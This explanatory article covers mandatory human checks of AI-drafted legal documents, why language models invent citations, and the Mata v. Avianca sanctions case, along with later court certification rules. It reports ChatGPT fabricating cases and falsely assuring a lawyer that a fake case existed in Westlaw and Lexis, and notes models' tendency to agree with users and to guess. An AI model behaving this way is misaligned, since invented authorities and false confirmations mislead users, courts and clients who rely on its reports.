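# Mandatory human verification of AI-generated facts and citations before documents are filed or sent

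## What a mandatory check is and why it is proposed

A mandatory check requires a person to verify a document's facts and citations before anyone can file or send it. The case for it has grown stronger since lawyers, police officers, doctors and consultants began drafting documents with large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products. These models can hallucinate, meaning they present as fact something invented or something their source does not support. An invented court decision has parties, a date, a court and a page number, just like a real one, so even a careful reader can't detect it without checking sources outside the document.

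### Four properties

Many organisations already tell their staff to check what an AI system writes. A mandatory check in the strict sense goes further, most obviously by blocking release. A brief cannot go to the court, or a message to the patient, until somebody has completed the check. Verification is tedious, and people can easily use a deadline to justify skipping it, so the block removes that option. It also helps people catch errors when they are easiest to correct, before an opponent, a judge or a patient has relied on the text.

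The check also leaves a record in the form of a verification log, which lists what the checker looked at, against which source, when and with what result. If a false citation gets through, the log helps a supervisor or a judge tell whether the check missed it or never happened. A dishonest person can invent the entries, but inventing thirty of them takes more nerve than signing a single statement that the check was done.

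Third, the record names the checker. Several people may work on a draft, and each may assume that another has opened the sources. Courts resolve this by holding the person who signs the document answerable for it. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025) describes a lawyer who blamed AI for bogus quotations in a motion. Judge Maya Guerra Gamble told him that she was "pinning my sanctions on your signature". Sanctions are penalties such as fines or orders to pay costs.

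Finally, the checker compares each claim with an authoritative source, meaning the official or accepted record, such as the court's own opinion or the patient's chart. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers who used AI to have a human review the result "using print reporters or traditional legal databases", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. Print reporters are the published volumes of court decisions. Checkers need some care even with these sources. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, attached an invented decision to his ruling as a warning. The two main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, both added its text and removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

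### What does not count as a check

Proofreading checks a document's language and internal consistency, and a hallucination can pass both checks. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. This was adequate as editing, but he would have had to read the decisions to correct the substance.

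A general duty of care is closer to a mandatory check, and lawyers have long had one. Under Rule 11, the US federal rule on signing court papers, a signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. But nobody asks for evidence of that inquiry until something has gone wrong. eDiscovery Today's *Texas Attorney* (2024) describes a lawyer who was under this duty but still filed a response without reading the cited cases or confirming that they existed.

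Asking the AI system whether it is right is the weakest substitute for a human check. Training shapes models to be agreeable, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that they tend to go along with users when a user most needs criticism. Getting the same answer twice doesn't confirm it either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT, prompted again, returned the same invented article titles with new years and new, mismatched index numbers. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave six language models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (the points a cited case decided) belonged there. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the right holding and offered "none of these" as an option. The models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those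 items. Most were cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better, but a hurried user is likely to be using a cheap model too.

### Why a model invents a source

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict which words come next in a very large body of text, and so picks up whatever recurs. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model need not make errors on regularities such as grammar, but cannot avoid errors on facts that lack repeated support in the training text, even if every sentence in that text is true. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of birthdays, where no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this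 first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. One model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Legal citations follow a rigid form that occurs millions of times, so a model reproduces it without error. But which case begins on page 348 of volume 995 is a one-off detail, like a person's birthday. The model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation with false content.

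Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.1) than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student bluffing in an exam. Access to a database of real cases helps because the model no longer has to reconstruct a reference from its training, but the user still has to confirm what the case decided. Demir notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

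### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts false citations into five kinds. The table lists them in order of difficulty for a person checking them with the source at hand. The examples come from real filings, except for the wrong page number, which the researchers planted in a brief as a test. The last column gives a hypothetical example of each kind of error applied to plain facts. A pincite is the exact page or paragraph a citation points to.

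| Kind of error | Example | What the checker must do | The same error in a plain fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)"; there is no such case | Look up the reference | A police report describes a search that never happened |
| Name and reference that do not match | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Look up the reference and compare names | A real test result appears under the wrong patient's name |
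| Wrong pincite | Page 511 for material on page 514 | Open the source at that page | A real event has the wrong date |
| False quotation | Words in quotation marks that do not occur in *Chambers v. NASCO* | Search the full text, word for word | A witness "says" something absent from the recording |
| Real source that does not support the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about proving defamation that the decision does not contain | Read the source and understand it | A dose comes from the patient's chart but belongs to another drug |

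Looking up a citation exposes an invented case but not a real case that is misused. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a quick skim of a misused case may even reassure the reader, because the case does concern a related area of law. The order of difficulty is somewhat different for software, which fails most often on page numbers because free databases frequently lack them.

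Plain facts are also harder to check than citations. With a citation, the checker knows where to look, but for a sentence about what a suspect did on a staircase, the checker must first work out which recording or note could confirm it. David Coale, a constitutional lawyer interviewed by the Washington Examiner, expects "hallucinated facts" to be the next problem for the courts.

Errors also enter documents that their writers would not call AI-written. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* describes an expert's declaration in *Concord v. Anthropic* that cited a non-existent article because someone had used Claude to format the references. The real article behind the garbled entry was later found. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found the proofreading tool Grammarly among the products involved in court incidents. A rule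 that applies only to people who admit to using AI would miss some of these cases.

### Small error rates, long documents

An error rate that sounds tolerable for one citation becomes intolerable for a whole brief. If each citation is false with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, a document with *n* citations contains at least one false citation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Liu and colleagues measured rates of 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. For a brief with 30 citations:

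- at 1.23%, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.9877³⁰, or about 31%;
- at 6.57%, it is 1 − 0.9343³⁰, or about 87%.

Both figures come from older ChatGPT models, so they illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe current systems. They are also low estimates for those older models, because the researchers counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names. But the arithmetic probably overstates the share of briefs with an error, because it assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in briefs on obscure questions, as seems likely, fewer briefs contain one at the same average rate.

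By the same formula, keeping the risk for a 30-citation brief below 1% would require an error rate of about one in 3,000 per citation. Spot checks are not enough. At the higher rate, a brief contains two false citations on average, and a reader who samples five of the thirty at random will miss both 69% of the time. The proposed check therefore covers every citation. Courts apply the same standard. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, counsel argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court did not accept this defence and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

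### How large the problem is

Most people cite the count of hallucinations in legal filings kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris who began collecting court decisions in April 2025 after finding little data for his own teaching. On 19 October 2026 his database listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority (a decision, statute or rule) for something it does not support. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

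The pace of new cases seems to be slowing, though the recent counts are provisional. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible. But Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the whole database at 712 cases on 29 December 2025, while the October 2026 figures imply 939 from before 2026. More than 200 older cases were therefore added later, and the counts for the latest quarters will presumably rise too.

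The database counts only detected cases, so it does not measure how common the problem is. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and Charlotin calls the universe of fake citations "necessarily wider". For an error to be counted, an opponent or judge must notice it, the judge must write about it, and someone must find the decision. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. The database may also overcount, because many entries list the use of AI only as "implied" and a few of these may be human errors. Totals also vary by source. For early June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw.

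There is no denominator for calculating how common fabricated citations are in court filings. Researchers in medicine can scan whole collections of papers, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites one such study that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. Court filings are harder to scan, partly because the US federal system charges by the page. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal to require courts to report every AI-related sanction centrally. That would improve the count of people caught but would not show how many cases go undetected. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered".

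### The case for the check, and the main doubt

Supporters of a mandatory check do not need to show that errors are common, because they argue mainly that a check takes little effort compared with the harm an error causes. Looking up a case is nearly free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup page and a bulk service that matches citations against more than 18 million in the CourtListener database. Much of the harm from errors falls on people who did not make them. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York who found five non-existent cases in one motion, complained that he had to research attorney misconduct when he should have been resolving a routine procedural matter. Bloomberg Law also reports a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order in Illinois that a firm and one of its partners pay $59,500 to the opposing lawyers.

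The imbalance is greatest for invented cases. It is smaller for misused ones because, as Hicks says, a lookup shows only that the case exists, and someone still has to read it. The other advantage is clear responsibility, because once a named person has signed a statement certifying the check, nobody can blame the software or a colleague.

The main concern is that people will sign without checking. Lawyers were already signing their filings before AI-generated errors began appearing in them, yet more than 800 of the matters in Charlotin's database involve licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Even conscientious checkers are prone to automation bias, which leads them to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Signing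 a certification also takes the same few seconds whether it is true or false. If a mandatory check adds only another signature, there is little reason to expect it to succeed where Rule 11 did not. A block and a detailed log might do better, but Charlotin's data cannot show this, because a false citation that someone removes before filing never reaches a judge.

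## Mata v. Avianca: a signature without a check

In March 2023 Peter LoDuca, a lawyer at the small New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, signed a court filing that his colleague Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. LoDuca had not opened any of the decisions it cited, and more than half of them did not exist. P. Kevin Castel, the federal judge in Manhattan hearing the case, later questioned both men under oath. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023 traces the error from the first prompt to the lawyers' admission. They had several chances to catch it. Schwartz even looked up one of the fake cases and found nothing, but the case stayed in the papers.

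### A claim that came too late

Roberto Mata flew from El Salvador to New York with Avianca on 27 August 2019. He alleged that an employee struck his left knee with a metal serving cart. He sued in a New York state court in July 2020, unaware that Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May, which automatically suspended lawsuits against the company. After Avianca came out of bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the first suit, and Mata filed a new one on 2 February 2022. Avianca moved it to federal court and, in January 2023, asked Castel to dismiss it, arguing that it was filed too late.

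The Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international flights, gives a passenger two years from arrival to sue. Mata's two years ended on 28 August 2021, about five months before the second suit. His lawyers replied that New York's three-year limit applied instead, and that in any case the bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the treaty's limit.

Existing decisions went against Mata's tolling argument. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger had made the same argument after American Airlines went bankrupt, and a judge in the Eastern District of New York had rejected it. Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, followed that reasoning and dismissed Mata's claim on the same day he imposed the sanctions. A lawyer with a working database would probably have found *Ireland* early and known the argument was weak. Schwartz was looking for cases that held the opposite,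 and there may have been none.

### Research in ChatGPT

Schwartz had practised for about thirty years, almost entirely on injury and workers' compensation claims in New York's state system. He could not appear in Castel's court, so LoDuca became the lawyer of record there and signed the filings, while Schwartz continued to do the work, including the research.

The firm paid for Fastcase, a legal database that costs much less than Westlaw or Lexis, but Schwartz found that he could not search federal cases on it. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), in *Amended Memorandum of Law*, their brief in defence of Schwartz and the firm, blamed a billing error that had switched off the federal database. He still had some access, since he later printed two of the disputed decisions from Fastcase. His defenders conceded that he could also have used Westlaw at a bar association library. Instead he used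 ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his children and the press and thought was "a super search engine".

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". It replied with general statements and no cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings in federal cases" and for "more cases", and ChatGPT produced names, citations and quotations that favoured Mata. At the hearing on 8 June, according to the reporter's notes published by Inner City Press, Castel asked Schwartz whether he had wanted to know what the law was or only wanted a case to support him. Schwartz asked for support in every prompt that Castel quotes in his order, and none of those prompts called for a case like *Ireland*.

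### What LoDuca signed

LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), filed on 1 March, is ten pages long and cites thirteen decisions. At least seven do not exist. Castel found that one of the real decisions supported the point it was cited for and that another partly did. The tolling argument begins with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts. It quotes "Varghese" at length, then quotes more than 200 words from *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, supposedly a 2008 decision. LoDuca signed a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that everything above it was true.

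LoDuca testified that he read the draft for flow and to check that it had "no large grammatical errors". There was no evidence that he had asked Schwartz anything about the research, even whether any cases went the other way. He explained that they had worked together for more than 25 years and that he trusted Schwartz.

Many firms rely on this kind of trust, and it was probably justified on the subjects Schwartz knew. But LoDuca knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, and he never claimed that Schwartz had any experience with the treaty or bankruptcy stays. He also did not know how Schwartz had done the research. Asking where the cases came from might have stopped the filing.

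### Looking up "Varghese"

A verifier would start with the citation, 925 F.3d 1339. It refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints federal appeals decisions. That page belongs to a different case from a different court, so a single lookup exposes the problem. *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) lists what Castel had found under several of the citations by 4 May and what the Eleventh Circuit's clerk had told him. The table combines those results with the findings in his sanctions order.

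| Detail to look up | In the fake "Varghese" | In the real records |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter citation | 925 F.3d 1339, Eleventh Circuit | *J.D. v. Azar*, a D.C. Circuit decision that begins on page 1291 |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Party | Varghese | No party of that name in the Eleventh Circuit since its electronic records began in 2010 |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | The first two sit on the Eleventh Circuit; Higginbotham is a Fifth Circuit judge |
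| Internal citation | *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* |
| Internal citation | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
| Internal citation | *In re Rimstat*, apparently on the bankruptcy stay | A real case, but about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct |

Checking the judges' names is the weakest test here. Two of the three belong to the right court, and Maulsby and colleagues pointed out that an asterisk beside Higginbotham's name could suggest a visiting judge. Someone who checked only whether the judges were real would have been reassured. The case name *Zicherman* could mislead in the same way, because the Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996. That case concerned the damages relatives can recover after a death, not bankruptcy.

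Reading the text would also have exposed the fabrication. The version Schwartz submitted in April begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". In March, though, Schwartz had only ChatGPT's excerpts, so the citation was the obvious thing to check. He should have questioned even the year, since his defenders quote ChatGPT as dating the case to 2009, while the filing dates it to 2019.

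Checking every citation in the filing would have taken thirteen lookups. Two of the fake cases had only Westlaw numbers, so a firm without Westlaw would have had to check them at a library or through a colleague. The other fakes had citations to published reports, except one that used an Illinois court's own numbering.

Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, and he admitted that he had looked for "Varghese" and could not find it. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he looked before the March filing or only before the April one, but he told nobody that he couldn't find the case. He remembered thinking "Maybe it's unpublished," or that maybe access was difficult. The first guess does not fit, because a Federal Reporter citation indicates that a case has been published. Two of ChatGPT's other cases had also turned up on Fastcase, which gave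 him something to compare "Varghese" with.

The search correctly returned nothing, but Schwartz assumed the database was incomplete. A mandatory check would have blocked the citation at that point, but the firm had none. LoDuca could not act on the search because he had never heard about it.

### Ten weeks of warnings

Avianca's lawyers checked the cases, which Mata's lawyers had not done. In a five-page reply on 15 March, they told the court that they could not locate most of the cases and that the few they had found did not support Mata's arguments. They listed seven by name. LoDuca, who had signed the filing, forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz, who had not signed, read the reply but did not tell LoDuca what it said, so LoDuca did not know that the filing had been challenged.

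Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find them either. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of them, and warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca failed to comply. Schwartz understood from this that the judge could not find the cases. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Castel found that the lie had helped to hide that Schwartz was doing the work.

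Schwartz then went back to ChatGPT and asked it for the opinions. His defenders later accepted that at this point he should have gone to a law library or to a colleague with Westlaw. On 25 April, LoDuca signed the resulting affidavit, which attached eight documents. Two were real decisions from Fastcase, and six were excerpts that ChatGPT had made up and the affidavit attributed to an unnamed "online database". LoDuca also swore that he could not locate *Zicherman*, although his own March filing had quoted more than 200 words of it. There is no sign that either lawyer asked where those words had come from.

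Schwartz said at the hearing that he carried the affidavit twenty feet to LoDuca's office, where LoDuca looked it over and signed it. LoDuca had not seen a draft. Schwartz then notarised the signature, but he had reused a document from another case, so the notarisation was dated 25 January, three months early. Neither man noticed. Nobody had yet compared the attached opinions with a court's records.

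On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. In *Affidavit*, filed on 25 May, Schwartz (2023) acknowledged that the six cases came from ChatGPT and that he was at fault for not confirming them. He also said he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but under questioning on 8 June he agreed that he had done no other research apart from a failed search on Fastcase.

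The affidavit came with screenshots in which Schwartz asks ChatGPT whether "Varghese" is a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that Westlaw and Lexis both had it. The affidavit makes it look as if Schwartz asked as a precaution before filing and was misled. On 6 June, however, he declared that he had asked only after Castel's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake. Maulsby and colleagues give both versions in the same brief. One passage says he knew the case was fake and wanted to show how far ChatGPT would go to mislead him, while another says he saw no reason to doubt its assurance. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Whenever Schwartz asked, ChatGPT's answer could not verify the case.

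### What Rule 11 demands of a signer

Rule 11 requires at least one lawyer, or the party personally if there is no lawyer, to sign every paper filed in a federal case. By signing, that person certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the paper's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Until a 1983 amendment added the duty to investigate, a signer could largely satisfy the rule by reading the paper and believing that there were good grounds for it.

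Castel applied this to invented cases, reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law. The appeals court above him agreed in *Park v. Kim* (2024). It held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" their authorities, in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

The duty continues after filing. Since 1993 the rule has also covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and leaves it in a pending motion can break the rule again. Neither LoDuca nor Schwartz withdrew the March filing, even after admitting the cases in it were fake.

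The duty is also personal. In *Business Guides* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for its truth and reasonableness. The Court saw this as consistent with an earlier ruling that sanctions fall on the lawyer who signs and not on the firm. Under the current rule, a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Castel found no such circumstances in the Levidow firm's case.

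The standard for sanctions depends on who starts the proceedings. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that the court can punish conduct that was objectively unreasonable. If the judge acts alone, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no grace period. To compensate, the federal courts in New York require proof of subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyer actually knew or intended, so careless research would not have been enough for sanctions in *Mata*.

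For the defence, Maulsby and colleagues argued that bad faith requires actual knowledge, and cited one of Castel's own earlier decisions in support. They wrote that Schwartz had not imagined a search tool could invent cases, and that ChatGPT's warning that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information" would be true of almost any website. They added that no lawyer would knowingly attempt a fraud that was certain to be discovered so quickly. For LoDuca, they relied on *Braun*, a 2015 decision that had spared a junior lawyer who trusted false information from his colleagues.

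The argument about fraud is fair, and Castel did not find that either man had set out to invent cases. He relied instead on conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Courts can treat this as equivalent to knowledge. By 25 April Schwartz had Avianca's reply, the judge's orders and his own failed search, which seems enough to meet that standard. Castel noted that the lawyer in *Braun* had no reason to suspect a falsehood, whereas LoDuca had avoided learning the facts by not reading Avianca's reply.

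### What Castel punished

Castel wrote in his opening paragraph that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance, although people often describe the case as one in which a court fined two lawyers for using ChatGPT. His court, the Southern District of New York, has since told lawyers that it does not prohibit such tools but that unchecked reliance on them may violate Rule 11. ChatGPT has a narrower role in the grounds for the sanctions, where Castel counted it against Schwartz that the April affidavit concealed the source of the opinions.

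ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* comes closer to Castel's reasoning. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply or his orders. All his formal findings against Schwartz concern the April affidavit and the explanations that followed it. The law firm Steptoe overstated Castel's point in its summary by claiming he said he would not have sanctioned lawyers who confessed at once.

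Castel's first finding against LoDuca concerns what he signed on 1 March, before anyone had raised a doubt. Castel held that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was an act of bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with the subject and that the firm's research tools were limited. The other two findings concern the April affidavit, which LoDuca swore to without any basis, and his lie about the vacation. A prompt confession would have prevented those two findings but not the first, and it might well have spared Schwartz altogether.

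The original failure to check was therefore a ground for punishing the signer, but not the man who did the research. As Castel drew the line, the bad-faith standard that applies when a judge acts on their own initiative separates lawyers who made no inquiry from those who made some, but is much less useful for telling a careful check from a poor one. A lawyer who had opened two of the thirteen decisions and missed the fakes would have been in a stronger position than LoDuca, even though that check would not have helped Avianca or the court. Later certification rules are meant to be more specific about what the signer must do.

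Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and the firm, so the court could collect the whole sum from any of them. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter a repetition, and he thought the publicity had already provided much of that deterrence. He also considered their remorse, their clean records and the absence of any financial motive. He did not award Avianca its legal costs, which it had not requested. He ordered the lawyers to send letters enclosing the ruling to Mata and to every judge named as the author of a fake opinion. He declined to require an apology because a compelled one would not be sincere. Law360's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* page records that they apologised anyway, to their client and seven judges.

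In his first footnote, Castel described a smaller mistake by the lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm. Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger's original *Memorandum of Law* (2023), filed two days before the hearing, opens with a table of authorities, which lists the sources the brief relies on. The table includes three fake cases, *Miller v. United Airlines*, *Varghese* and *Zicherman*, among genuine decisions on sanctions, each with a citation and the pages of the brief where it appears. The lawyers knew these cases were fake and had to discuss them in order to explain them, but whoever or whatever compiled the table apparently picked them up with the real ones. Counsel caught the error on their own and filed a corrected version on 8 June. Castel called it an innocent mistake and used it to show how easily fake opinions spread.

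## Court rules that make the signer verify

By 2 June 2023, six days before Judge Castel questioned the lawyers in *Mata*, the Texas judge Brantley Starr had issued a standing order on generative AI in court filings. A standing order is a judge's own rule for every case in that judge's courtroom. Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* describes Starr's as apparently the first on this subject. Hundreds of American judges have since issued orders or guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts*. Most assume that somebody must check what AI has written. Judges disagree about whether that duty should depend on AI use at all, whether filers must tell the court they used AI, and how much proof of the check to demand.

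### Starr's certificate

Starr required every lawyer to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human being had checked whatever it had drafted. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces, he reasoned that AI tools make things up and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath to set aside bias and serve the law. He thought them useful for divorce forms or for predicting questions at oral argument, but not for legal briefs. Anyone who believed a product was accurate enough for briefs could ask his permission to use it and explain why.

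The certificate's weak point was its timing. The version Hunton quotes, which also covers people without lawyers, was due with the notice of appearance, the document that identifies who is acting in a case. Few of the briefs usually exist by then, so the certificate was mostly a promise about future work and could not show that anyone had checked a particular brief. Still, LoDuca would have had to sign a statement about AI before filing anything, which might have prompted him to ask how Schwartz did his research.

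### The certificate the Fifth Circuit dropped

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a similar statement with each brief. *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* would have added it to the certificate on which lawyers already confirm their word count and typeface. The filer would tick a box stating either that no generative AI program was used to draft the document, or that one was and all the text it generated had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The court could strike the brief and punish the signer for a material misrepresentation.

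*Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that more than a dozen lawyers and a federal judge raised concerns about the Fifth Circuit's AI rule. Many thought the certificate repeated duties they already had. In the comments published by the Fifth Circuit (2024), Brian King of New Orleans pointed out that a lazy lawyer could always paste in a stranger's brief from the internet, and that courts had never needed a special rule against it. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer in Maryland, recalled a prisoner, mentioned in a 1972 Supreme Court opinion, who cited invented cases such as *Aesop v. Fables* and wrote eloquent decisions to go with them. Other prisoners began citing them too.

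Elefant also doubted that lawyers could answer the question on the form. She had used a legal search engine to prepare her comment and could not tell whether it used AI. The Institute for Justice's *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024) describes how a lawyer at a firm could unknowingly make a false certification. One lawyer copies an AI-written answer from Westlaw into a research memo, and a colleague reuses the memo in a brief and certifies in good faith that no AI was involved.

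The Institute, a public-interest law firm, was more worried about stigma. It compared a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to draft a whole motion with one who writes the motion himself and asks ChatGPT only to make a section clearer. Both would tick the same box, so the second lawyer might fear that judges would read his brief with suspicion. To avoid this, he could give up a useful tool, or lie about using it with little risk of being caught.

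Other commenters found the proposal too weak. Alan Goldstein, a lawyer in California, objected that "a human" could be anybody, and wanted the review done by a lawyer admitted to the court or someone working under one. Gary Sasso, who ran the firm Carlton Fields, complained that a firm could let ChatGPT write a brief and have a first-year lawyer confirm that its cases existed and said what the brief claimed, without anyone looking for opposing cases or better arguments. This is a fair criticism of any verification rule. If Schwartz had checked every citation in March 2023, he would have removed the fakes, but he still might not have found *Ireland*, the decision that defeated his argument.

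Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed a version that did not mention AI. Filers would certify that someone had checked all citations and legal analysis for accuracy. Elefant suggested something similar.

The court adopted neither version. In its June 2024 statement, quoted in King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024), the court reminded filers that existing rules already required careful checking and added that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". The reminder seems to contain a citation error, since it cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which King & Spalding describes as concerning the forms for notices of appeal.

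### Rules that apply when someone uses AI

John Cronan, a judge in the same court as Castel, demands more evidence of verification than Starr or the Fifth Circuit proposed. His *Individual Rules and Practices in Civil Cases* (Cronan, 2025) requires a signed certification from every attorney who signs a filing prepared with an AI tool, including everyone named in the signature block. Each attorney must state whether they personally reviewed the filing's legal authorities and factual assertions. If they did, they must describe "in detail the steps taken to verify the accuracy" of those that came from the tool. If an attorney doesn't comply, Cronan may strike the filing or impose sanctions.

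The Southern District of New York's *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) turns this into a one-page form. It has a box for admitting that no review took place, which is itself a violation, and five blank lines for describing the review steps. Five lines are too few to log the verification of thirty authorities. But a lawyer who writes that she opened every case on Westlaw gives a judge a specific claim that could be checked against her search history, which is much more to test than a ticked box.

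Cronan (2025) has a parallel certification rule for people without lawyers. He relied on it in *Button v. Doherty*, a September 2025 decision summarised by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. The plaintiffs had cited non-existent cases and attributed statements to a magistrate judge who never made them. Cronan warned them that any later filing prepared with AI could be struck if it lacked the certification.

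Oklahoma's highest criminal court, the Court of Criminal Appeals, issued a shorter rule on 18 February. Its *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) covers any part of a document that generative AI "produced or modified", and requires the party or their counsel to ensure that "a person responsible for the document" has verified that part as accurate. The rule therefore applies even when a lawyer uses AI only to make their prose clearer. The lawyer doesn't have to disclose this use, so the only added work is a careful rereading.

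The Oklahoma sanctions are more troubling. Besides striking the document or finding contempt, the court may treat the affected issue as waived and refuse to consider it. In a criminal appeal, waiver could punish a convicted client for a lawyer's carelessness, and the rule has no test for when that would be fair.

Local Rule 9011-1 of the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York requires filers to "review and verify any computer-generated content", but it doesn't require disclosure. Greenberg Traurig notes that the court borrowed the rule from the Eastern District of Texas, where the original applied only to people without lawyers. In October 2025 the Texas court announced it would extend the duty to everyone from 1 December because it was seeing more filings with unchecked AI output. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local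 Rule* (2025) attributes the change to lawyers' growing reliance on AI.

New York's state courts adopted Part 161 in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York's Part 161*. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) applies the rule to civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts from 1 June. The policy permits AI and does not require filers to disclose its use. Under an appendix that LexBlog reproduces, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must "independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material", and their signature certifies that they have done so.

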